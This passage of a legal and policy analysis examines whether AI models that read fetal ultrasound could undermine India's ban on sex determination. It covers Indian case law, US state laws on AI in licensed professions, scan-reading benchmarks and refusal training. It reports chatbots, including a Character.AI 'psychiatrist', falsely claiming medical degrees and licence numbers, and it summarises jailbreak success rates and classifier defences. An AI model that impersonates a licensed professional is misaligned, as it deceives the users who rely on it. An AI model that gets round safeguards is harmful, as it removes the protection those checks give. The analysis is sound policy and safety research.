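Google argued in an affidavit that people are allowed to read about illegal acts. It said that plenty of information exists about bombs, murder and prostitution, and that the constitutional right to free expression includes a right to receive such information. The Solicitor General objected that this argument went against the letter and spirit of section 22, and Google's lawyer promised another affidavit to clarify it.

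Civil liberties groups sided with Google on this point. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017) objected that the orders were undermining free expression online. *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, an entry in WILMAP, a Stanford database on the liability of internet companies, warns that auto-blocking could remove legitimate information about reproductive rights and sexual health. It also reports criticism of the complaints agency for having no procedure to review its decisions and for bypassing the one in section 69A of the Information Technology Act, India's usual law for blocking websites.

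The Court answered that the orders restricted only what section 22 already prohibited. That answer would be fair if somebody read each page before removing it, but a keyword block works on the search term alone, so it removes a campaign against sex selection along with an offer of a test. Still, the critics were describing a risk, and nobody seems to have counted how many lawful pages the companies hid. The number may be small if the companies only disabled autocomplete.

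There is just as little evidence that the orders worked. At the last hearing, the government said the agency passed on every complaint and the search engines removed the content, but Parikh said the agency had been ineffective and the material was still there. A year later, *Pre-Natal Sex Determination* (2018), a written answer from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare to the lower house of parliament, reported that the experts had met the companies on 24 January 2018, the last day of the six weeks. It listed the bodies the government had set up but did not give the number of complaints or deletions. No published study seems to have tested whether the blocking reduced illegal tests.

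There are reasons to expect at most a small effect, since the women in Mishra and Jain's investigation reached their doctors through relatives and agents, and a search engine could only tell a family where to get a test. A model that reads scans could perform part of the test itself, so blocking it would withhold something more valuable, if the block worked.

Keyword blocking would work poorly on a general AI model, because a user can upload a scan and ask for a description of everything visible in it without using a forbidden term. Deleting material within 36 hours of a complaint would not help either, because there is no page to delete. Only the user sees the answer, and they have it immediately.

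### An AI company under the PCPNDT Act

Suppose a couple in India photograph the screen during a routine scan and upload the picture to a chatbot, which tells them the fetus is a girl. No Indian court seems to have decided whether the company behind the chatbot has committed an offence, so the answer has to come from the wording of the Act, which judges could read in more than one way.

Section 5(2), which forbids any person from communicating the sex of a fetus, seems to fit best. Software is not a person in Indian law, but the General Clauses Act of 1897, which supplies default definitions for Indian statutes, defines "person" to include companies. A prosecutor would argue that the chatbot's words are the company's because the company built the chatbot, runs it on its own servers and profits from it.

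The company could reply that it communicated nothing. None of its staff saw the image or knew the answer, and courts usually expect some guilty knowledge before they convict anyone. The couple supplied the image, asked the question and used the chatbot as a tool, much as they might have used a textbook on fetal anatomy.

The textbook comparison seems weak for a chatbot that the company operates, because a textbook doesn't identify the sex of a particular fetus. It is much stronger for an open-weight model on the couple's laptop, because the developer has no part in the conversation and may not know it took place. If the husband reads the answer and tells his wife, he is the one who has communicated the sex.

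The company might also claim protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Shreya Singhal*. Section 79 shields companies that carry other people's information, and it generally requires that they neither select nor modify what they transmit. A search engine's operator can at least argue that it only points to pages that others wrote. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its maker has a weaker claim to be a mere carrier than Google had.

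**Conducting a test.** Section 6(b) forbids anyone to conduct a prenatal diagnostic technique, "including ultrasonography", to determine sex. The couple's scan was lawful because the clinic did it for a medical purpose. Whether the chatbot also conducted a technique depends on whether ultrasonography includes reading the image as well as making it. A radiologist in another city who read the same image to find the sex would probably not escape liability by arguing that someone else had performed the scan. On that reasoning, the chatbot's reading counts too. However, section 6(b) requires a purpose of determining sex, and a general-purpose model has no such purpose until a user asks it to determine the sex.

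Section 3B bans the sale of an ultrasound machine, imaging machine, scanner "or any other equipment capable of detecting sex of foetus" to anyone not registered under the Act. The ban covers any equipment with that capability, whatever its maker intended. If a model counts as equipment, a company breaks the law whenever it sells an unregistered customer in India an ordinary subscription to a model that can read scans, even if the customer only wants help with spreadsheets.

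A court might well avoid that result. When general words follow a list, judges often limit them to things of the same kind, and everything on this list is a machine. Parliament also chose broader wording in section 22, which refers to "any other technology capable of undertaking determination of sex". A model can't detect anything without a picture. A free download is also not a sale, although the rules under the Act partly address this by forbidding the supply of such equipment "whether on payment or otherwise". Those rules cover only equipment, so a prosecutor would still have to show that software is equipment.

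The company's clearest risk is under section 22, on advertising. Promoting fetal sex detection as a feature in India would break that section under any reading, including Google's. If the chatbot only answered the couple's question, the outcome would depend on the dispute that the Supreme Court left open.

An AI company might risk a heavier penalty for advertising the service than for providing it. Anyone who advertises illegally faces up to three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees, while a company that breached section 5(2) would probably face only the residual penalty, which carries a 1,000-rupee fine. It is also uncertain whether the couple could be punished, because the Act applies to people who seek the help of a clinic, a doctor "or any other person" for a forbidden test, and a model running on their laptop is not a person.

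Section 26 extends a company's guilt to whoever was in charge of the business, unless they prove that the offence happened without their knowledge or that they exercised "all due diligence" to prevent it. Diligence could plausibly include training the model to refuse and testing whether it does. But a manager who never checked could try to plead ignorance instead. The *CompuServe* and *Prodigy* cases raised the same problem, because the company that screened its users' posts ended up worse off. The section limits this defence by also making officers liable for offences that result from their neglect.

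These measures do little against a company with no staff or assets in India. The government could have the company's website blocked, and Yahoo India's answer about yahoo.com implies it might need to, but people would still have any copies of an open-weight model they had saved.

### American laws on AI in licensed work

Since 2025, several American states have directly regulated AI that does a licensed professional's work. Some of their laws ban the work itself, while others ban claiming to be a professional or selling a certain kind of product.

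| Measure | What it targets | Who is liable | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | The act: therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Any person or company that provides or offers it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, 2025 | The claim to provide mental health care, and products programmed to provide it | The company that provides the AI | Up to $15,000 per violation |
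| California, 2025 | The claim to hold a health care licence | Whoever develops or deploys the AI | Court orders and existing penalties, with each use a separate violation |
| Utah, agreement signed in 2025 | Permits an act: renewing prescriptions | The company, to anyone harmed | The state can end the agreement |
| Pennsylvania, lawsuit of 2026 | Practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence | The company, if the state wins | A court order to stop |

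The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has the broadest ban on conduct. No individual or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's licensing department investigates violations and sets the penalty after a hearing. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they may not use it to communicate therapeutically with clients, make decisions or detect emotions.

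A general-purpose chatbot is a difficult case under this Act. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health", which could include a chatbot comforting somebody after a divorce. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but it's unclear whether a conversation counts as material. The state would have to decide whether a company provides therapy when a user asks its chatbot for it.

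The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) deals with that problem by narrowing the ban. A company may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide care that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. It also may not state or imply that its system can provide such care, or call any part of it a therapist or a doctor. An app built as a therapist is illegal even if it is labeled as software. A general-purpose model that can act as a therapist is probably legal if nobody makes such claims about it. Nevada's therapists face discipline from their licensing boards if they use AI directly with patients.

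In India, a product ban like Nevada's would cover an app called something like "Boy or Girl?" but not the general-purpose models that could do the same thing. The ban would be both easy to enforce and incomplete because it would cover only products that advertise the banned use.

California restricts only the claim that an AI system's health advice comes from a licensed professional. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the rules against falsely using a health professional's title to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses one in its advertising or answers. The system also may not imply that its advice comes from a licensed human. The existing licensing boards enforce these rules, so a medical board can now take a software company to court. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the aim is to put these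 companies under the same oversight as anyone else who misuses a title. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) reports that the state's main doctors' association co-sponsored the bill. The analysis lists the board's own first tasks as a newsletter item and, if needed, a new enforcement code.

A rule against false titles would not help enforce India's ban, because a chatbot could truthfully say that it is not a doctor and then correctly name the sex of the fetus. The Illinois statute is the closest of these to what India needs, since it prohibits the service regardless of quality. Its maximum penalty is also roughly a thousand times the fine an AI company would probably face under section 5(2).

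Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have followed Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### A psychiatrist named Emilie

Pennsylvania is testing whether an existing licensing law covers chatbots. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, whose website lets people talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise, or attempt to offer to practise, medicine without a licence. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and it is seeking a court order rather than damages. Fortune (2026) reports that the governor's office called the case a "first of its kind enforcement action".

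The main evidence is a conversation between a state investigator and a character named Emilie, whose description on the site read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to Michigan Public's (2026) summary of the lawsuit, the investigator described feeling sad and empty, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could judge if medication might help, the chatbot replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed a degree from Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,500 times by mid-April, according to TechTarget.

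The false licence number makes this an easier case than most. A company in this position can argue that users know a role-playing character is fiction, but the state has a strong reply when the character gave its investigator a licence number in answer to a direct question. If Pennsylvania wins mainly because of the number, the ruling will offer little guidance on a chatbot that gives the same medical opinion without claiming to be anyone. A ruling that giving the opinion was itself the practice of medicine would apply to every general-purpose model that answers health questions.

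The case also shows how little one lawsuit covers. A month later, a reporter tried characters on five other sites, and all five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*).

Other lawsuits rely on different laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) mentions a case in which Kentucky uses its consumer protection law to accuse the same company of exposing minors to harm. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California over medical advice from ChatGPT that he calls dangerous and inaccurate. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he alleges the advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Suits like his depend on an injured user who is willing to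 complain. A family that learned the sex of a fetus from a chatbot would have got what it wanted, and would admit to an offence by suing.

### Utah lends out the prescriber's authority

Utah has instead suspended part of its licensing law for one company. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in early 2026. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle, and the AI checks for side effects and drug interactions before it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of medication. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and a licensed pharmacist still dispenses the pills.

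The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. Each renewal still carries a human prescriber's name, but the division also promises not to discipline that person merely for being named, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Anyone Doctronic's system harms can still bring a claim against the company. The agreement therefore largely replaces the threat to a professional's licence, on which India's whole system depends, with the company's liability and its contract with the state.

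In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that each prescription renewal is a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the board's role is advisory and that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch. It adds that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In later phases, a physician would check renewals soon after the AI issued them, and eventually would check only a random sample.

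So the trial had not yet tested what happens without the professional. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the system's safeguards protected typical users well. In May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should also have to see a patient's existing medical record.

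Utah can set such detailed conditions because it deals with one named company that wants its permission. The company verifies who its users are, sends the state monthly reports and would lose its legal protection if the state ended the agreement. India could offer a similar arrangement to a company that wanted to sell scan-reading software to registered clinics, though its regulators have reportedly refused to allow AI for ultrasound. The developer of a general-purpose model that can read scans without having been designed to has no reason to apply.

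## Tests of what AI systems can do without the professional

A family needs three things to learn the sex of a fetus without a radiologist's cooperation: a suitable image, a correct reading of it, and a model that gives the answer instead of refusing. Researchers have tested how well AI reads fetal scans and how much it helps untrained people take them. They mostly wanted to improve care where sonographers are scarce, so their results apply only indirectly to India's ban.

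### How well general models read fetal scans

The largest public test is *Fetal-Gauge* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, December 2025), which merged 13 public collections of fetal ultrasound into a benchmark of 42,036 images and 93,451 multiple-choice questions. It tested 15 models that accept both images and text on 21,468 of the questions. One was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other 14 were open-weight models, six of them specialised in medicine.

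The models had to name the standard cross-section (plane) shown in an image, judge whether the image met clinical standards, work out which way the fetus was lying, classify a scan as normal, benign or malignant, and name the structure inside a red box. None of the tasks involved the sex of the fetus.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. The last column shows Llama 3.2 after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

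| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the plane | 26 | 66 | 40 | 89 |
| Judge the quality of the view | 47 | 62 | 55 | 67 |
| Work out the fetus's orientation | 24 | 23 | 23 | 82 |
| Diagnose | 35 | 20 | 23 | 48 |
| Name the boxed structure | 25 | 58 | 31 | 85 |
| All questions | 26 | 55 | 33 | 85 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 15 models. It answered about twice as many questions correctly as guessing would, which is still far too few for a clinic, and it did worse than guessing on diagnosis. There were only 38 questions that all 15 models answered correctly.

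The weakness most relevant to identifying fetal sex is probably difficulty with small structures. GPT-5 named 85% of the large boxed structures but only 48% of the small ones, and the anatomy that reveals a fetus's sex is small. The models also seemed to rely on overall shape. None recognised one plain view of a kidney, and most mistook it for a section of the brain or heart, which is also roughly oval.

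The overall scores may understate how well the models do on real patients. About 19,000 of the images show phantoms, the dummies sonographers practise on, and nearly all the models did better on scans of real people.

GPT-5's lead may come from its training data, which Alasmawi and colleagues think may have included fetal scans. None of the medical models had fetal scans in its reported training data, though Lingshu, the best of the downloadable models, had trained on ultrasound scans of adults. If Alasmawi and colleagues are right about GPT-5, OpenAI may have taught it to read fetal scans without intending to.

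The last column of the table matters more for a ban than GPT-5's score. Llama 3.2 scored not far above chance before fine-tuning and 85% after it, so an open-weight model's poor score is little guide to how well it could do once fine-tuned. The 85% probably overstates the model's ability, because all but 599 of the test questions came from collections that had also supplied training images. The model might do worse on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Fine-tuning was less effective for another open model, Qwen2.5-VL, which improved from 24% to 52% and then got worse with further rounds of training.

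### Newer models and better tools

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, put 3,205 questions to newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 63% and GPT-5.4 scored 54%, where guessing would get 37%. To compare tests with different guessing rates, we can calculate how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score each model covered:

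(score − guessing) ÷ (1 − guessing)

GPT-5 on Fetal-Gauge: (0.55 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.39

Gemini 3 Flash on the 2026 test: (0.63 − 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.41

The 2026 test included measurements, which the models did badly, so the apparent lack of progress may be misleading. One task was to estimate the area of the fetus's stomach, in at least one example in pixels, which no doctor would do by eye. GPT-5.4 got 11% of those questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was right 91% of the time when asked which of four body parts an image showed. Telling the sex of a fetus is closer to recognising a body part than to measuring one, so the 91% figure may be the better guide.

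Hu and colleagues also built a system in which GPT-5.1 uses specialised programs to recognise and measure fetal anatomy. Several instances of the model, each with different instructions, then weigh the evidence. The system scored 88%, while GPT-5.1 on its own scored 54%. The specialised programs were trained on different datasets from those in the test, so this result is more convincing than the fine-tuned score on Fetal-Gauge. Testing a chatbot without tools can therefore greatly underestimate what it can do with the right ones.

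General models are much further from replacing the radiologist's whole examination, which involves many images and hundreds of possible abnormalities. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation*, using material from 12 medical centres. On their measure of clinical content, GPT-5 caught about one finding in eight. Their own specialised model caught more than one in four, still a minority. GPT-5 scored 72% for accuracy, but a model that identified no findings at all scored 46%.

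However, a family that only wants to know the sex of the fetus needs one answer from one good image rather than a whole examination. A model could therefore help the family get around the ban even if it were useless as a radiologist.

Published tests also lag behind the models that people use. *UltraG-Bench* (2026), a general ultrasound benchmark from September, used GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 as its commercial models, and developers have since released stronger ones. The scores above are therefore better treated as a minimum for today's general models.

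### The missing test of fetal sex

No published study seems to have tested whether a general-purpose model can tell the sex of a fetus. Developers may have tested this privately, but public evidence doesn't show whether a current chatbot would do better than chance.

Fetal-Gauge and Hu and colleagues' benchmark reuse existing public collections, so they can only cover features that somebody has already labelled. Borundiya, Navruzyan and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images*, knew of no public collection labelled by sex, so the lack of a test doesn't mean that the task is hard. They gathered about a thousand suitable images themselves, which suggests that the shortage of data is not a very large obstacle.

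Specialised software can identify fetal sex under favourable conditions. Kaplan, Ekinci and colleagues (2022), in *PFP-LHCINCA*, reported 99% accuracy on images of 671 fetuses from a Turkish hospital. Two earlier studies by other researchers, using 100 images or fewer, reported 63% and between 90% and 94%. But a radiologist with five years' experience of fetal scans had taken every picture in the Turkish study and enlarged the relevant part, so the software replaced only the last and easiest part of the radiologist's work. A family with a souvenir picture of the baby's face has no comparable image to give a model.

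Human experts can also be highly accurate. Borundiya and colleagues cite a study in which specialists judged fetal sex correctly 70% of the time at 11 weeks and 99% at 12. In another study they cite, the specialist could not determine the sex in 55 of 496 pregnancies, mostly the earliest ones. An expert with good equipment can therefore determine the sex about a month sooner than the Indian health ministry's handbook suggests.

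It would be a mistake to treat a model's poor accuracy as a safeguard. Suppose that 1,000 families, half of them expecting a girl, ask a model that is right with probability p. Suppose also that they all believe it and abort whenever it answers "girl". Then:

girls aborted = 500 × p

boys aborted = 500 × (1 − p)

The total is 500 whatever the value of p. At 99% accuracy the families abort 495 girls and 5 boys, and at 60% they abort 300 girls and 200 boys, so the weaker model only distorts the sex ratio less. Real families would presumably trust a chatbot less if they heard that it was often wrong, though the experience of fraudulent operators' customers in India suggests that some would not find out in time. A confident wrong answer is worse than a refusal, so a developer can't assume that a model that reads scans badly is harmless.

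### Six hours of training

A sonographer normally watches the screen while moving the probe to find the right view. In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe across a pregnant woman's abdomen in a fixed pattern without having to interpret the images. Software then estimates the age of the pregnancy from the recording.

*A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* describes a version that Google's researchers designed for mobile devices. They compared its estimates with sonographers' standard measurements on conventional machines. Before looking at the results, they decided to count the AI as no worse than those measurements if its average error was less than one day larger. Both sonographers and novices performed the sweeps, some with low-cost equipment.

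A separate 2024 study by researchers at the University of North Carolina (UNC) compared how accurately novices with an AI tool and expert sonographers estimated gestational age. It enrolled 400 pregnant women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the novices were off by 3.2 days on average and sonographers with high-end machines by 3.0 days, according to *AI tool accurately estimates gestational age*, a summary from AONL, an American nursing organisation. UNC's *AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024) describes the novices' device as handheld.

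AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* summarises a July 2026 study in which Google tested its own approach again. The researchers adapted an existing model with scans from 120 women in Chicago, then evaluated it on 192 other women there and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. The scans were done by five operators who had never used ultrasound before.

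| Site | Operators | Training | Sweeps rejected | AI's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2 | A handout, verbal instructions and a brief demonstration | 7.9% | 4.1 days |
| Nairobi | 3 | Six hours of hands-on practice | 1.8% | 4.3 days |

Across both sites, the AI's estimates were off by an average of 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for standard clinical assessment. Five operators are too few to show how a typical beginner would do, and the extra training is only one of the differences between the sites. Still, the result fits with an earlier meta-analysis, *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, which puts the average error at 2.55 days for blind-sweep videos and 4.32 days for still images. Those two figures come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that plenty of footage can make up for not aiming the probe.

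Researchers are now extending the method to earlier pregnancies and other health workers. *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI system on undirected sweeps in London, although experienced sonographers held the probe. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned trial in which midwives will scan 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

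None of these studies tried to determine fetal sex, and their success in estimating gestational age doesn't show that the same method would work for sex. Age can be estimated from the size of the head, the abdomen or the thigh bone, so a sweep that misses one of them may well catch another. Determining sex requires a clear view of one small area, which the fetus's position may block. A sonographer can wait for the fetus to move or try another angle, but somebody following a fixed pattern doesn't know when that view is missing.

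The research weakens the assumption that only a trained person can produce a useful scan. Jeffrey Stringer, who worked on the North Carolina study, told Healio (2024), a medical news site, that the tool "jumps over two traditional barriers to ultrasound access", expensive equipment and trained sonographers. India's ban relies on both barriers. The novices in Nairobi had six hours of practice, while most Indian doctors would need a six-month course.

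This leaves India with an awkward choice between wider access to prenatal scans and strict control of ultrasound. In *How are researchers using AI to help pregnant women access ultrasounds?*, a post on Google's blog, Lanquist (2026) presents blind sweeps as a way to bring prenatal scans to more people. Villages in Chhattisgarh with no radiologist are an obvious place to use them, but a health worker there could not lawfully hold the probe. A programme that put handheld scanners in thousands of villages would also give officials thousands more machines to track.

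### When ordinary people use the model

Most of the benchmarks above give the model the right image and a clear question, which ordinary users would have to supply themselves. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of medical self-assessment, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

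When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with fewer than 44.2% for participants using them. These participants did no better on either measure than those without a chatbot. They often left out important details and did not always pick out the right suggestion when a chatbot made one.

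The three chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. A newer model that asked better follow-up questions might close much of the gap. But a medical benchmark alone would not have revealed the gap, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast of what the public can do with a model that is based only on benchmark scores.

Chatbots also do well in obstetrics when a professional has already prepared the material. *Performance of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in Bing* tested older chatbots on 110 written ultrasound reports, and ChatGPT-4 analysed about 84% of the findings correctly. A family in India couldn't learn the sex of a fetus this way, because a lawful report doesn't mention it. They would need to use the ultrasound image instead.

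It is hard to say whether the gap would be as wide for scans. In some respects the task is easier than self-diagnosis, because the user doesn't have to describe symptoms and the answer is a single, unambiguous word. But the user must choose the picture, and someone who can't read a scan can't tell whether a picture shows the relevant area. They may upload a useless one and get a guess in return.

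The novices in the blind-sweep studies did much better than the people with chatbots, probably because the method left them little to decide. They followed a set pattern, and software rejected poor recordings. If there were an equally foolproof method for determining sex, the results of the chatbot trial would give little reassurance that people still need a professional. A general-purpose model that could show a user what was wrong with a picture would be a step toward such a method.

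### What remains when reading is cheap

Suppose that models soon read fetal sex as reliably as a radiologist does. A family's chance of learning it from a model would still be a product of three things:

chance of getting a usable image × chance of a correct reading × chance that the model answers

If only one family in ten comes home from a lawful scan with a usable image, then at most 100 families in 1,000 can succeed, even with a perfect model that never refuses. If an illegal operator will make the image on request, nearly every family can get one, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the model. Controls on machines and images therefore matter more as models get better at reading the images, provided that the controls work. The trade in unregistered portable scanners shows that people already get around them.

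Clinics could also control which images families take away, since a family may photograph the screen or take home a recording. A clinic could keep phones out of the scanning room and hand out only a single picture that it has checked. The blind-sweep results suggest that full recordings need the most caution, because software can extract information from footage even when nobody was aiming the probe at anything. Patients sometimes need their images for a second opinion, but the clinic could send those directly to the other doctor.

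Easy access to AI that can read scans also complicates Phutke and colleagues' proposal for image archives that operators can't delete. At present, such an archive is of little use to anyone who can't read a scan. With a capable model, any employee who could copy the files could sell what the scans show, even if the doctor who made them disclosed nothing.

Rules for clinics do nothing about unqualified operators with portable ultrasound machines. If handling the probe is as easy to learn for this purpose as it was for dating a pregnancy, the machine would be the only thing these operators need that the state could try to keep from them.

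Professional services that consist entirely of text have no such bottleneck. Someone who wants legal advice or therapy from a chatbot needs neither a probe nor an image held by a clinic. Illinois can fine a company that offers AI therapy, but there is no equipment like an ultrasound machine for the state to register or seal. At present, users are limited largely by their own difficulty in describing the problem and using the answer, as the British trial found, and developers have a strong commercial reason to remove that difficulty. A state that wants to withhold a text-only service has to rely on the model's refusals or on the company's control over who may use it.

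## Experiments on training models to refuse

If a model can read a fetal scan, the most direct way to uphold India's ban is to train it not to tell anyone the sex. Developers already train models to refuse other requests, and researchers have measured how often this works and how often it hinders lawful users. No published test seems to cover fetal sex, so the best evidence comes from studies of requests about weapons and ordinary medicine.

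### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. They then train it to refuse, usually starting from a written policy on which answers are acceptable in each risky subject.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to apply a safety policy. To make a training example, the developers attach the relevant part of the policy to a risky question and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model checks the answer against the policy, and the developers discard unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the question and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the question alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing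 it each time.

In the next stage, the model answers many questions, a scoring model grades each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In ordinary preference training, people or another AI pick the better of two answers, and the scoring model learns from those choices. OpenAI's safety scores instead measure how closely an answer follows the written policy.

Companies can also add a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. They can make the classifier stricter or looser without retraining the main model.

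### Limiting the answer instead of judging the user

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered fully when they worded the question as an engineering problem but refused when they began it with "Tell me how to", although both versions asked for the same information.

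In 2025 OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions, which limit what the answer contains. The scoring models give each answer a mark between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful alternative might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to refuse in this way.

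OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse anyone who states an intention to do harm.

To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. AI graders marked the models' answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use. On prompts that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. In the matched pair, the version with the new training also did better on these prompts, but not on openly malicious ones, and it did slightly worse on malicious requests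 about crime.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

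In the matched pair, which is the fairer comparison, safe completions made answers slightly safer and much more helpful. Their main benefit therefore seems to be that lawful users get more help. Reviewers still rated one answer in ten unsafe.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

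A safe completion about a fetal scan could describe the heart, the spine and the fetus's growth and leave out the sex, which is close to what Indian law requires of a radiologist. However, the failures would not be milder. A vague account of how to make a weapon is less dangerous than a precise one, but a hint about the sex of a fetus reveals as much as stating it, as the doctor with the blue pen showed. A model could reveal the sex by writing "she" once in a paragraph about the spine.

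### Programs that screen the conversation

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on classifiers, for a system meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on what to allow and block. For instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The developers used these rules to generate artificial training examples. In the first version of the system, one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output.

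Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

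*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the question because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself. To save money, the system first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity when it writes an answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It then passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

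The table shows how the design developed. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, tested again | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
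| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

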